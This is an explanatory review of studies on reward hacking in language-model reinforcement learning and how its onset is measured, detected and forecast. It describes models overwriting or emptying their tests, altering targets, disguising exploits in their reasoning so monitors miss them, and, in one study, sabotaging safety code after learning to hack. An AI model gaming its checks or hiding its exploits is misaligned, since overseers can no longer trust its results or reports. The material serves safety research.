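When developers use reinforcement learning to train a language model on code, the proxy reward is usually whether a program passes its tests, and the true reward is whether it solves the problem. A model can earn the proxy reward without solving the problem by interfering with the tests or the software that runs them. Researchers can track the hack rate throughout training by rechecking each program with tests that the model can't tamper with.

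The best-known case comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on exploitable coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned of the loopholes either from its prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts.

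The model learned to hack its tests and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. For example, it sabotaged safety-related code and cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on the documents did not by itself raise the model's misalignment score, so the increase came during the reinforcement learning in which it learned to hack. If this holds generally, the onset of hacking is a warning of wider misbehavior as well as bad code.

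### The open-model reproduction

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because Claude's weights and Anthropic's training environments are private. In March 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reported a reproduction with open models by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute. They used competition problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and left three loopholes in the tests.

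| Source of knowledge about the loopholes | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that describes them and forbids their use | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| Synthetic documents | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

With the prompt alone, the models learned to hack under most of the KL penalty strengths that Golechha and colleagues tried.

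Training on the documents taught the models about the loopholes but barely changed their behavior. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned the specific loopholes 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. But the trained models almost never exploited a loophole unless the prompt described it. Reinforcement learning led them to act on this knowledge only after Golechha and colleagues encouraged exploration, for instance by sampling more answers per problem.

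The link with misalignment was weaker than in Anthropic's experiments. The highest misalignment score after document training was 12.8%, for a 7B Olmo model, and most of it came from one test in which the model can frame a colleague. The model failed that test 65% of the time and each of the other three at most 5.5% of the time. The published score equals the sum of the four failure rates divided by six, so two tests that Golechha and colleagues had dropped as unsuitable seem to count as zeros. Averaging only the four remaining tests would give 19.3%.

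The documents also raised the misalignment scores of the 32B Olmo model and the 120B GPT-OSS model before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiments. Some of these two models' misalignment therefore can't be a result of learning to hack. Golechha and colleagues measured misalignment throughout training in only one run. In the others, they tested only a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked, so those runs can't show whether misalignment rose when hacking began.

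In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of exploitable coding environments, without describing the hacks in documents or prompts. Both learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. However, both scored about the same on Anthropic's six misalignment tests as they had before training. Those scores were close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test. Both models did show emergent misalignment when fine-tuned on insecure code instead. The onset of hacking is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has become dangerous in other ways.

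### Prohibitions and hidden reasoning

A more recent experiment supports the finding that models hack even when the prompt forbids it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps on 1,461 hard problems. They counted an answer as a hack only if it met three conditions:

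- it contained one of the known exploits;
- it passed the exploitable tests;
- it failed a strict check that blocks those exploits.

When Hu and colleagues inspected 400 answers that this rule had labeled as hacks, all 400 were hacks.

When the prompt described the loopholes, the share of answers that passed the exploitable tests rose, while the share that passed the strict check stayed near zero. Telling the models not to hack delayed the rise and reduced it modestly. All four models also learned to hack from documents alone, unlike the GPT-OSS models in the earlier reproduction.

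One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues gave the documents to base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Golechha and colleagues did the same with Olmo, but they used the finished, publicly released versions of GPT-OSS. Perhaps new documents have less effect on a finished model's behavior. But GPT-OSS-120B isn't generally resistant to learning to hack, since it did so in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments without any documents.

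An engineer who monitors the models' reasoning for hacking could miss its onset. The reasoning hid or disguised the exploit in about 30% of the hacks that followed document training for the two Qwen models, and in nearly all of them for Llama and Gemma. A stronger KL penalty had a similar effect in a few of Golechha and colleagues' runs, where the model kept reasoning about how to solve the problem and then submitted a hack.

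### Failed hacks, honest attempts and successful hacks

Hacking does not always start from zero and rise. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. The model could also include a test function of its own, which replaced the real one, although the prompt never suggested this. Training went through three phases:

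1. Until about step 10, many answers included a new test function. Most of these hacks failed because the function contained genuine checks that the model's own solution didn't pass.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems. They rarely succeeded.
3. After about step 25, the models replaced the tests again, this time with functions that checked nothing. These hacks succeeded and soon dominated training.

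The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

GRPO can explain the first change. When only one answer in a group succeeds, GRPO strongly reinforces it, whether it is a hack or, as here, an honest solution. Each honest success therefore makes the failed hacks in its group less likely. But GRPO does not penalize hacking as such, and a hack that works gets the same 3.5 points as a correct solution.

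The second change is also expected given the rewards. Even after 200 steps of training without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved only 15.2% of the test problems. At that rate, an honest answer that compiles earns about 0.5 + 3 × 0.152 ≈ 0.96 points on average, while a test function that checks nothing earns 3.5 points however hard the problem is.

Wu and Tang tested this explanation in two ways. First, they replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems without returning to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, still returned to it. Second, they capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256 answers. The lower the cap, the sooner both models began to hack successfully.

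Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing answer looks like, which helped them hack more effectively later. The caps are evidence against this, because models that learned less from correct answers found the successful hack sooner. A simpler explanation is that a few answers happened to include a test function that checked nothing, and training reinforced those answers.

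By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of tests that allowed it and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. Without access to the tests, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for models trained without the loophole. So the models had also lost much of their ability, or at least their tendency, to solve these problems honestly.

### Why an early decline is no reassurance

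At step 20 of these runs, hacking attempts were declining and honest attempts were increasing. The hacking attempts declined only because they received no reward. The loophole was still open, and honest solutions were still rare. An engineer who looked at the runs at that point might have mistakenly concluded that training was correcting the problem.

Hacking seems to start suddenly and without warning if the engineer counts only successful hacks, because their rate was low at first and then rose quickly. But the rate of attempted hacks was high from the first step, so failed attempts were the best available warning. A monitor that checks only high-scoring answers would have missed most of them.

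Hacking has also returned after a decline in other experiments. In several of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to near zero, and it then learned to hack again, more robustly than before. They have no explanation for this. The collapse may have been an instability of the training algorithm, since the reward fell along with the hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded prohibition to the prompt midway through training. The hack rate fell but soon recovered, because the reward for hacking had not changed.

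Wu and Tang detected hacks in the LeetCode runs using the model's hidden states. They took pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one in which someone takes an illegitimate shortcut and one in which they don't, and computed the average difference between the hidden states for the two. Scoring answers along this direction separated hacks from other answers with an AUROC of 97%, compared with 51% to 57% for directions for verbosity, formality and code style. Unlike the activation monitor in the previous section, this detector needs no examples of coding hacks. But its average score rose together with the hack rate rather than before it, so it would be more useful for recognizing hacks than for forecasting them.

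### Countdown-Code

In the LeetCode runs, the models discovered the successful hack during reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model has already seen a few hacks in its training data. In its number game, the model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both.

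The two rewards differ only in what they check. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test reports success. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem, whatever the model did to the files. An answer is a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 13:

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
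| 2 × 3 + 7 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 + 3 + 7, with the files unchanged | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 + 3 + 7, with the target changed to 12 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The experimenters can compute the true reward of every answer exactly, as in the simulators. But the definition of a hack misses answers that disable the test and also solve the problem.

The hacks got into the training data by accident. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. This is a common way to filter data, but it can't remove hacks, which by definition earn the proxy reward. About 1.2% of the kept solutions, or fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced when it couldn't find an answer.

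Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on o4-mini's solutions before reinforcement learning. Hack rates still started near zero, but in several models they rose sharply within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. The final figure depended partly on how the models generated their answers. Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96.3% of tests when it always chose the most likely next token, but in 85.0% when it sampled from its usual probabilities.

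Fine-tuning by itself did not cause the hacking. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the example hacks from the data and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B, its hack rate stayed near zero and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they compared for that model. The examples also influenced how the model hacked. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, disabled the check, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without examples, changed the target to a number it could reach.

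Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to hack even after fine-tuning on the bad examples, and Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20%. To test whether a larger share of hacks would change this, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking began later with 5% than with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate reached about 80% with all three shares, even though a 5% share is only 100 hacks, fewer than the original dataset contained. So the share of hacks probably matters more than their number, though the smaller dataset also had far fewer honest solutions.

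The true reward gave little advance warning of hacking. It leveled off at about the time hacking began in the two models that learned to hack without fine-tuning, and it fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. A test of the fine-tuned models just before reinforcement learning would also have found almost no hacking.

### Hacks that reinforcement learning did not find

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a failed attempt to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, and each problem description included a hint that could in principle let a model work out the exploit. The group varied the training settings and the mix of loopholes and let models try again after feedback. Even so, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

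EleutherAI measured hacking as the reward on the exploitable tests minus the reward on secure tests. In one published run, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of the gap wasn't hacking, because genuine but buggy solutions also passed the exploitable tests when those tests covered too few cases.

The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt asked for them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to hack, but Qwen did so less readily, which EleutherAI suspects is why it learned to hack so slowly.

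However, Qwen 3 models learn to hack in other environments. In Wu and Tang's LeetCode environment, the 4B and 8B versions ended with hack rates of 79% and 75%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B learns to overwrite its tests. Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking in Countdown-Code but learned it from documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Resistance in one environment is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in another.

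### Conditions for an abrupt onset

These results suggest that an abrupt onset requires a model to produce a working exploit at least occasionally. If a model exploits a loophole in 0.1% of its answers, a training step with 256 answers has a 23% chance of including at least one exploit, and a step with 512 answers has a 40% chance. This is consistent with *SimHack*, which found in a similar LeetCode environment that sampling more answers per prompt can make the onset earlier. Prompts, documents and bad examples can all make the first successful exploit more likely.

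The exploit must also earn clearly more than honest work. Both of Wu and Tang's tests support this, and it may be why hacking spread so easily on problems that the models could hardly ever solve. A steady advantage is then enough to produce what looks like a jump. Suppose that every training step multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.2:

| Initial hack rate | Steps to reach 10% | Steps to reach 50% | Steps to reach 90% |
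|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 51 | 63 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 38 | 50 |
| 1% | 13 | 25 | 37 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes 24 steps in each case, and a higher initial rate only makes the rise start sooner. In a plot of the first case, the hack rate would look like zero for about 40 steps, although the odds were growing by the same factor at every step. Real training is less regular, because the advantage of hacking changes as the model gets better or worse at honest work.

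Hacking is probably also more likely to emerge when one exploit works on nearly every problem, as in the LeetCode environment and Countdown-Code, because each success reinforces the same behavior everywhere. With EleutherAI's 26 kinds of loophole, an exploit that succeeds on one problem may earn nothing on the next. But Yudelson and Ivanov designed one of their environments so that no single exploit would always work, and both of their models still found one that worked on every problem.

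## Planted rewards that let the onset be timed

To measure the hack rate in a coding environment, researchers have to discover which exploits a model uses and write a check for each one. They can avoid this work by planting an exploit themselves. They take an ordinary task and add a bonus to its reward for something irrelevant, such as the word "silver" in a text about exercise. The original reward is the true reward, and the total with the bonus is the proxy reward. A program can find every answer that contains the word, so the researchers know the hack rate at each training step.

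### One rewarded word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a set of such experiments from May 2026. The company, which offers hosted model training, trained the roughly billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. A run can take as little as 30 minutes and cost $0.64.

In most runs, the prompt asks for a short text that follows certain rules. The prompt about exercise has nine, including no commas, exactly five sentences and at least two uses of the word "energy". The reward for an answer is

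(1 − w) × visible + w × hidden.

The visible reward is usually the share of rules that the answer follows. The hidden reward is 1 if the answer contains the planted word, which the prompt never mentions, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden reward's weight w is 0.2, following one more of the nine rules adds 0.8/9 ≈ 0.09 to the total reward, while including the planted word "silver" adds 0.2.

To find out how the rarity of an exploit affects its onset, Prime Intellect dropped the rules and asked for a story about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded a different word. The third column, added here, multiplies the initial frequency by 128:

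| Word | Stories containing it before training | Expected number per batch | Steps until half of the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | Over 100 |

"Tuesday" has no natural place in a forest story, yet it appeared in 47.7% of the stories at step 100 and was still spreading. Prime Intellect concludes that rarer exploits are slower to take off, but that none is too rare to be found. The run shows that a frequency of 0.16% is not safe, but it doesn't rule out a lower frequency that is safe in practice, because a rarer word might not have spread before training ended.

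The relationship seems to steepen below 1%, although the company describes it as flattening there. In the company's own figures, each doubling of the initial frequency saves about 15 steps between "ocean" and "midnight", but only about 3 between "midnight" and "forgotten".

The lowest frequencies are very uncertain. All six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, as they would be if the company had counted words in 640 stories. If so, "ocean" occurred in three stories, "copper" in two and "Tuesday" in only one. The true frequency of "Tuesday" could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.87%.

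### A toy model of takeoff

A simple model, derived here and not taken from the post, gives an idea of how these times should depend on the initial frequency. Suppose one exploit earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. Let p be the exploit's probability and θ = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, which training can adjust.

1. A small increase in θ raises the log-probability of an exploiting answer in proportion to 1 − p and changes that of any other answer in proportion to −p.
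2. The average reward is p. After subtracting it, an exploiting answer has a relative score of 1 − p and any other answer has −p.
3. Plain policy gradient moves θ by the average product of the two, which is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).
4. GRPO also divides each relative score by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)). It therefore moves θ at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

The exploit thus spreads slowly while it is rare and speeds up as it becomes common. Let o = (1 − p₀)/p₀ be the initial odds against the exploit. Integrating the two rates gives the time until p reaches 50%, up to a constant that depends on the learning rate:

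- plain policy gradient: o − 1/o + 2 ln o
- GRPO: 2(√o − 1/√o)

Halving the frequency of a rare exploit roughly doubles the time to onset under plain policy gradient but lengthens it by only about 41% under GRPO. If the odds of the exploit instead grew by the same factor at every step, as in the example for coding models, the time to onset would be proportional to ln o.

The next table sets the constant in each case so that "forgotten" takes 11 steps, as it did in the experiment:

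| Word | Observed | Constant growth of the odds | GRPO | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | Over 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

GRPO's rate comes closest overall. Plain policy gradient would be far too slow for rare words, and constant growth far too fast. But with only five words and uncertain frequencies, the comparison can only rule out a large mismatch, not confirm the formula.

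The good fit is a little surprising because, by default, Prime Intellect's training software subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would make plain policy gradient the relevant case. These runs may have divided by it, but the post does not state which setting they used. The optimizer might also explain the fit. Adam, a common choice, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. While an exploit is rare, that size is roughly proportional to √p, so Adam's division has much the same effect as GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

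In the model, p is a smooth quantity, but this approximation fails for the rarest words. When a word appears in 0.16% of stories, a batch of 128 contains 0.2 examples on average, so about four steps in five contain none and can't directly reinforce the word. The start of learning then depends on chance, and could come at quite different times in two otherwise identical runs.

Small groups also slow the start. The GRPO formula implies a relative score of about 25 for an exploit with a probability of 0.16%, but a lone exploiting answer in a group of 16 can score only √15 ≈ 3.9. This may partly explain why "Tuesday" took longer than 88 steps.

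The rise looks like a jump, as it does with constant growth of the odds. At GRPO's rate, "Tuesday" would take 88 steps to go from a frequency of 0.16% to 50%. The first 54 steps raise it only to 1%, the next 25 to 10%, and the last 9 to 50%.

### Easy, hard and moderately hard tasks

Prime Intellect also kept the planted word fixed at "silver" and varied how the rules counted toward the visible reward:

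| Visible reward | Its course during training | Steps until half of the answers contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the answer follows every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest rule only | 1 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the answer follows any rule | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Share of all rules followed | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Share of seven rules followed | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

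The hack spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible reward, either because the task was too hard or because the model had already mastered it. The company's explanation is that the hack and the visible task compete for the little information each training step carries, and the visible task takes up most of the update while the model can still learn from it.

The toy model can make this more precise. Let V be the variance of the visible reward within a group, and suppose that the visible reward doesn't depend on whether the answer contains the planted word. GRPO then moves θ at a rate proportional to

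w p(1 − p) / √((1 − w)²V + w²p(1 − p)).

If all answers earn the same visible reward, V is zero, w cancels out, and the earlier rate applies. But if the visible reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 and w is 0.2, the hack spreads at only about 24% of its speed without competition when the hack rate is 1%. At a hack rate of 50%, it spreads at 78% of that speed. A moderately difficult task therefore delays the onset more than it slows the later rise.

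The measured differences fit this account only loosely. The two runs in which the visible reward could gradually improve are 19 steps apart, but the faster one is only 7 steps behind the run that rewarded following any one rule. The post gives one number per setting and doesn't show how much results vary between random seeds, so some of the order could be due to chance.

In another run, the company added a rule that no word may contain the letter "v". Every answer with "silver" breaks this rule, yet the hack became stronger. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the rule made it harder to improve the visible reward honestly. The penalty for "silver" may have been too small. With ten equally weighted rules and w = 0.2, an answer loses 0.08 by breaking one rule and gains 0.2 from the planted word.

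Adding an instruction to the prompt also affected the onset in unexpected ways. In the 1B model, the hack took off at step 64 without an instruction, at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colors, and at step 51 when it permitted the model to optimize for any scoring pattern. A 3B model hacked at step 66 without an instruction and at step 53 with the prohibition, but did not hack within 100 steps with the permission. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes the word "silver" more likely, even in a prohibition. This fits the toy model, in which a higher initial frequency would make the onset earlier. In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, by contrast, a prohibition delayed hacking, though those prompts described the loopholes with or without it.

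### Variance and side effects

In every hacking run, the hidden reward's variance in each group peaked within two steps of takeoff, which the company defines as the hack rate passing 50% and staying above it. This timing follows mostly from arithmetic, because a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50%. The peak isn't a useful alarm, because it adds no information beyond the hack rate and an engineer who doesn't know about the hidden reward can't compute it.

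The early part of the variance curve is more informative, because the variance climbed with the hack rate as it rose from near zero to about 50% over roughly 20 steps. An engineer could look for changes in word use during that period without knowing which word earns the bonus. When training rewarded "Tuesday", nine other words the company tracked changed in frequency by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model had switched to a different kind of story in which a weekday made sense. But rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes, because a copper key fits easily into a forest story. Some hacks would therefore leave few traces of this kind.

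All these results come from a company's own post, which also announces free computing credits for people who run similar experiments on its platform. The planted hack is unusually simple, and all the evidence except the 3B runs comes from one small model. The experiments are best treated as demonstrations of a mechanism that anyone can check cheaply.

### An AI judge with a planted bias

A keyword is easy to count, but developers often train models on the scores of an AI judge, whose unintended preferences are harder to isolate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment in which the researchers plant one such preference. Two copies of Qwen3.5-27B evaluate each answer. One scores it from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and this score is the true reward. The other checks only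 whether the answer has a particular feature. If it does, the proxy reward is the rubric score plus 0.5.

The researchers planted four biases on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (writing instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions), and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in all eight settings. The *lexical* bias favors certain words or phrases, such as "feel free" at the end of an answer. The *tone* bias favors blessings or polite closings, the *self-praise* bias favors answers that praise themselves, and the *format* bias favors a fixed three-part structure.

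Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight settings. It also made the models worse at the task they were trained on. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

### Two signals for one onset

CHERRL counts hacking as having begun only when two signals agree:

1. **The reward gap.** This is the average difference between the proxy reward and the rubric score. It equals half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.1 means that 20% of answers do.
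2. **The shortcut share.** Among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, this is the share in which a fixed program finds the planted feature.

The researchers average each signal over five steps. They then combine three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 combinations, they record the first step at which both signals pass. The onset is the step that occurs most often among the 12, and the interval runs from the earliest to the latest:

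| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The intervals show how sudden each onset was. When an interval is narrow, nearly any reasonable threshold gives the same onset, but the format bias spread so gradually that the choice of threshold can shift its measured onset by up to 142 steps. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of producing the format. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for the other three biases but in only 66% for the format. A hack that a model can't yet perform reliably may spread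 only as fast as the model learns it.

The second signal probably adds less than it seems. An answer with a rubric score of only 0.5 reaches 1.0 if it earns the bonus, while one without the bonus needs an almost perfect rubric score. Hacks are therefore overrepresented among high-scoring answers well before they are common overall. When two of the researchers read high-scoring answers from 10 to 30 steps before the interval, without knowing where they came from, they found self-praise in 90% to 100% of them. The onset in CHERRL marks when a hack becomes common in the whole batch, not when it first appears.

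### The size of the bonus

The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1. With the lexical bias on HealthBench, the onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with the usual bonus and step 70 with a bonus of 1. With the format bias on VerInstruct, it came at steps 316, 301 and 262 for the same three bonuses.

Part of this shift may come from how onset is defined. If the thresholds stayed the same, a gap of 0.1 requires a third of the answers to earn the bonus when it is 0.3, but only a tenth when it is 1. Measuring how often the feature appears avoids this problem. For the lexical bias, the frequency passed 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80 as the bonus increased, so a larger bonus did bring the hack forward. For the format bias, it passed 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. The bonus made almost no difference to these timings, so the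 earlier onset for the format bias looks like a measurement artifact.

### Why some biases took hold earlier

The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly a planted feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. An answer counts as good if its rubric score exceeds 0.5. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that any other answer has it. If 10% of good answers and 20% of the others contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.1/0.9)/(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.44.

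Onsets came later where the ratio was lower. This makes sense because training on the rubric score already reinforces features that good answers tend to have and discourages features they tend to lack. A bonus planted on a discouraged feature must first overcome that pressure.

But this evidence comes from only six runs. Their rank correlation is −0.83, and a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The two lowest ratios both belong to self-praise, so something else about self-praise could have delayed those onsets. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, so a feature in one answer out of a thousand can have the same ratio as a feature in half of them. The forest stories suggest that rarity matters a great deal, although *SimHack* found that the initial hack rate alone does not determine when the onset occurs.

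Hacking did not emerge in the two settings of tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. The researchers attribute this to rarity, since few instruction-following answers end with a blessing and few medical answers have a rigid three-part structure. They expect that both hacks would emerge in a longer run, but have not tested this.

### An agent that reads training logs

Since CHERRL supplies a reference onset for each run, the researchers could test whether a detector finds it from the information an engineer would normally have. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent is a language model with tools for reading samples, computing word statistics, running Python code and keeping a list of hypotheses. For each logged rollout, it receives the step number, prompt, answer, proxy reward and rubric, but not the two judges' separate scores.

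In successful runs, the agent first compares early and late answers to find a suspicious change. It then measures how common the change is at several steps, narrows down where it becomes more common, and reports an onset with supporting evidence. One version used Qwen3.5-plus, and another used the open model Qwen3.5-397B.

The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, which received the same logs and a prompt to look for reward hacking. They also tested a simple monitor that reads the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, with three examples from each, and has no tools or scores. The average errors, calculated here from the published totals, were:

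| Detector | Steps from the onset | Steps outside the interval | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 2 | 0 of 6 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 13 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 45 | 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 46 | 37 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 70 | 55 | 0 of 6 |
| Reasoning monitor | 72 | 57 | 3 of 6 |

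The agent's advantage over Claude Code with the same Qwen model suggests that the tools and search procedure matter, not just the model. Most of the agent's error comes from the format bias, where it chose step 383, still inside the wide interval, instead of 301. With so few runs, a single mistake can change the ranking. Opus 4.7 placed the onset of the format bias 180 steps too early, and without that run its average error would have been 19 steps, close to the agent's.

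These figures don't include false alarms, because the detectors were tested only on the six runs in which hacking occurred. The agent can finish without raising an alarm, but no published test shows how often it would do so on a run without hacking. The two settings without hacking and the runs without a planted bias could have been used to test this. As with Polynomaly's detectors, genuine improvement might set off an alarm.

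The agent was better at identifying when a change happened than what had changed. It described the tone bias as padding with commentary, and the larger version attributed the self-praise on HealthBench to a format template. An engineer who relied on such a description might fix the wrong part of the reward, although the quoted evidence could reveal the mistake.

The agent also worked on complete logs after training had ended, which makes the task easier because late answers show a hack in its most obvious form. An engineer trying to stop a run would have only the answers produced so far. Reading the intermediate steps is also essential. In a development test with another Qwen model, the agent noticed the lexical hack on VerInstruct but compared little more than the first and last checkpoints, and it reported an onset at step 631 instead of 116.

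## Forecasting the onset before hacking is common

The detection agent in CHERRL identifies when reward hacking began from logs that already include the onset. A forecast would be more useful because an engineer could change the training data, repair the tests or stop the run before hacking becomes common. Researchers have tried to forecast hacking by simulating a run in advance, asking the model about exploits while it trains, and estimating the probability of exploits that ordinary sampling almost never finds.

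### Simulating a run that has not started

*SimHack*, published in October 2026, introduces a simulator that predicts the training step at which half of a coding model's answers will be hacks. For each training problem, the simulator tracks only the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack, or something else, such as a program that fails. It doesn't represent the model's weights. The starting probabilities come from sampling the model before reinforcement learning.

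The simulator stores each problem's state as two log ratios, ln(p_correct/p_other) and ln(p_hack/p_other), and training adds an offset Δ to each. One simulated step works as follows:

1. For each problem in the batch, draw a fixed number of answers at random, using its three current probabilities.
2. Give each answer the relative score that GRPO would give it.
3. Multiply the score of each correct or hacking answer by a learned *influence*, which depends on the problem and the behavior. Average the results over the batch.
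4. For every problem, including those outside the batch, use a learned *responsiveness* to turn this average into a factor A and a shift b. Change each offset from Δ to Δ + ρ(AΔ + b), where ρ follows the learning rate.

The shift b can cause hacking to begin on a problem where nothing has changed yet, while A strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made. The full version represents each influence and each responsiveness with several numbers, and smooths the updates over successive steps.

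Suppose the batch for one training step has a single problem, which the model answers correctly 5% of the time, with a hack 2% of the time and in some other way 93% of the time. One of the 16 sampled answers is a hack, and the other 15 all earn the same low reward.

- The hack's relative score is √15 ≈ 3.87. With an influence of 0.1, the signal is 0.387.
- With a responsiveness of 1 and ρ = 1, the problem's hacking offset rises from 0 to 0.387. This multiplies the weight of hacking by e^0.387 ≈ 1.47. Once the three probabilities add up to 1 again, the hack rate is 2.9%.
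- A second problem, outside the batch, has a hack rate of 1% and a responsiveness of 0.5. Its hack rate rises to 1.2%.

The chance that the first problem's next 16 answers include a hack has risen from 28% to 38%. If the sample had contained neither correct answers nor hacks, nothing would have changed. Hacking can therefore start rising rapidly at different times in two simulations of the same run, as it does in real runs.

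The researchers fit the influences and responsiveness values to real training runs of a smaller model. They apply the update to the answers sampled in the real run, then compare the resulting probabilities with the observed shares of correct, hacking and other answers. Each observed answer adds the negative logarithm of its predicted probability to the loss, so an answer predicted at 5% adds 3.0 and one predicted at 50% adds 0.7.

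### A comparison with five real runs

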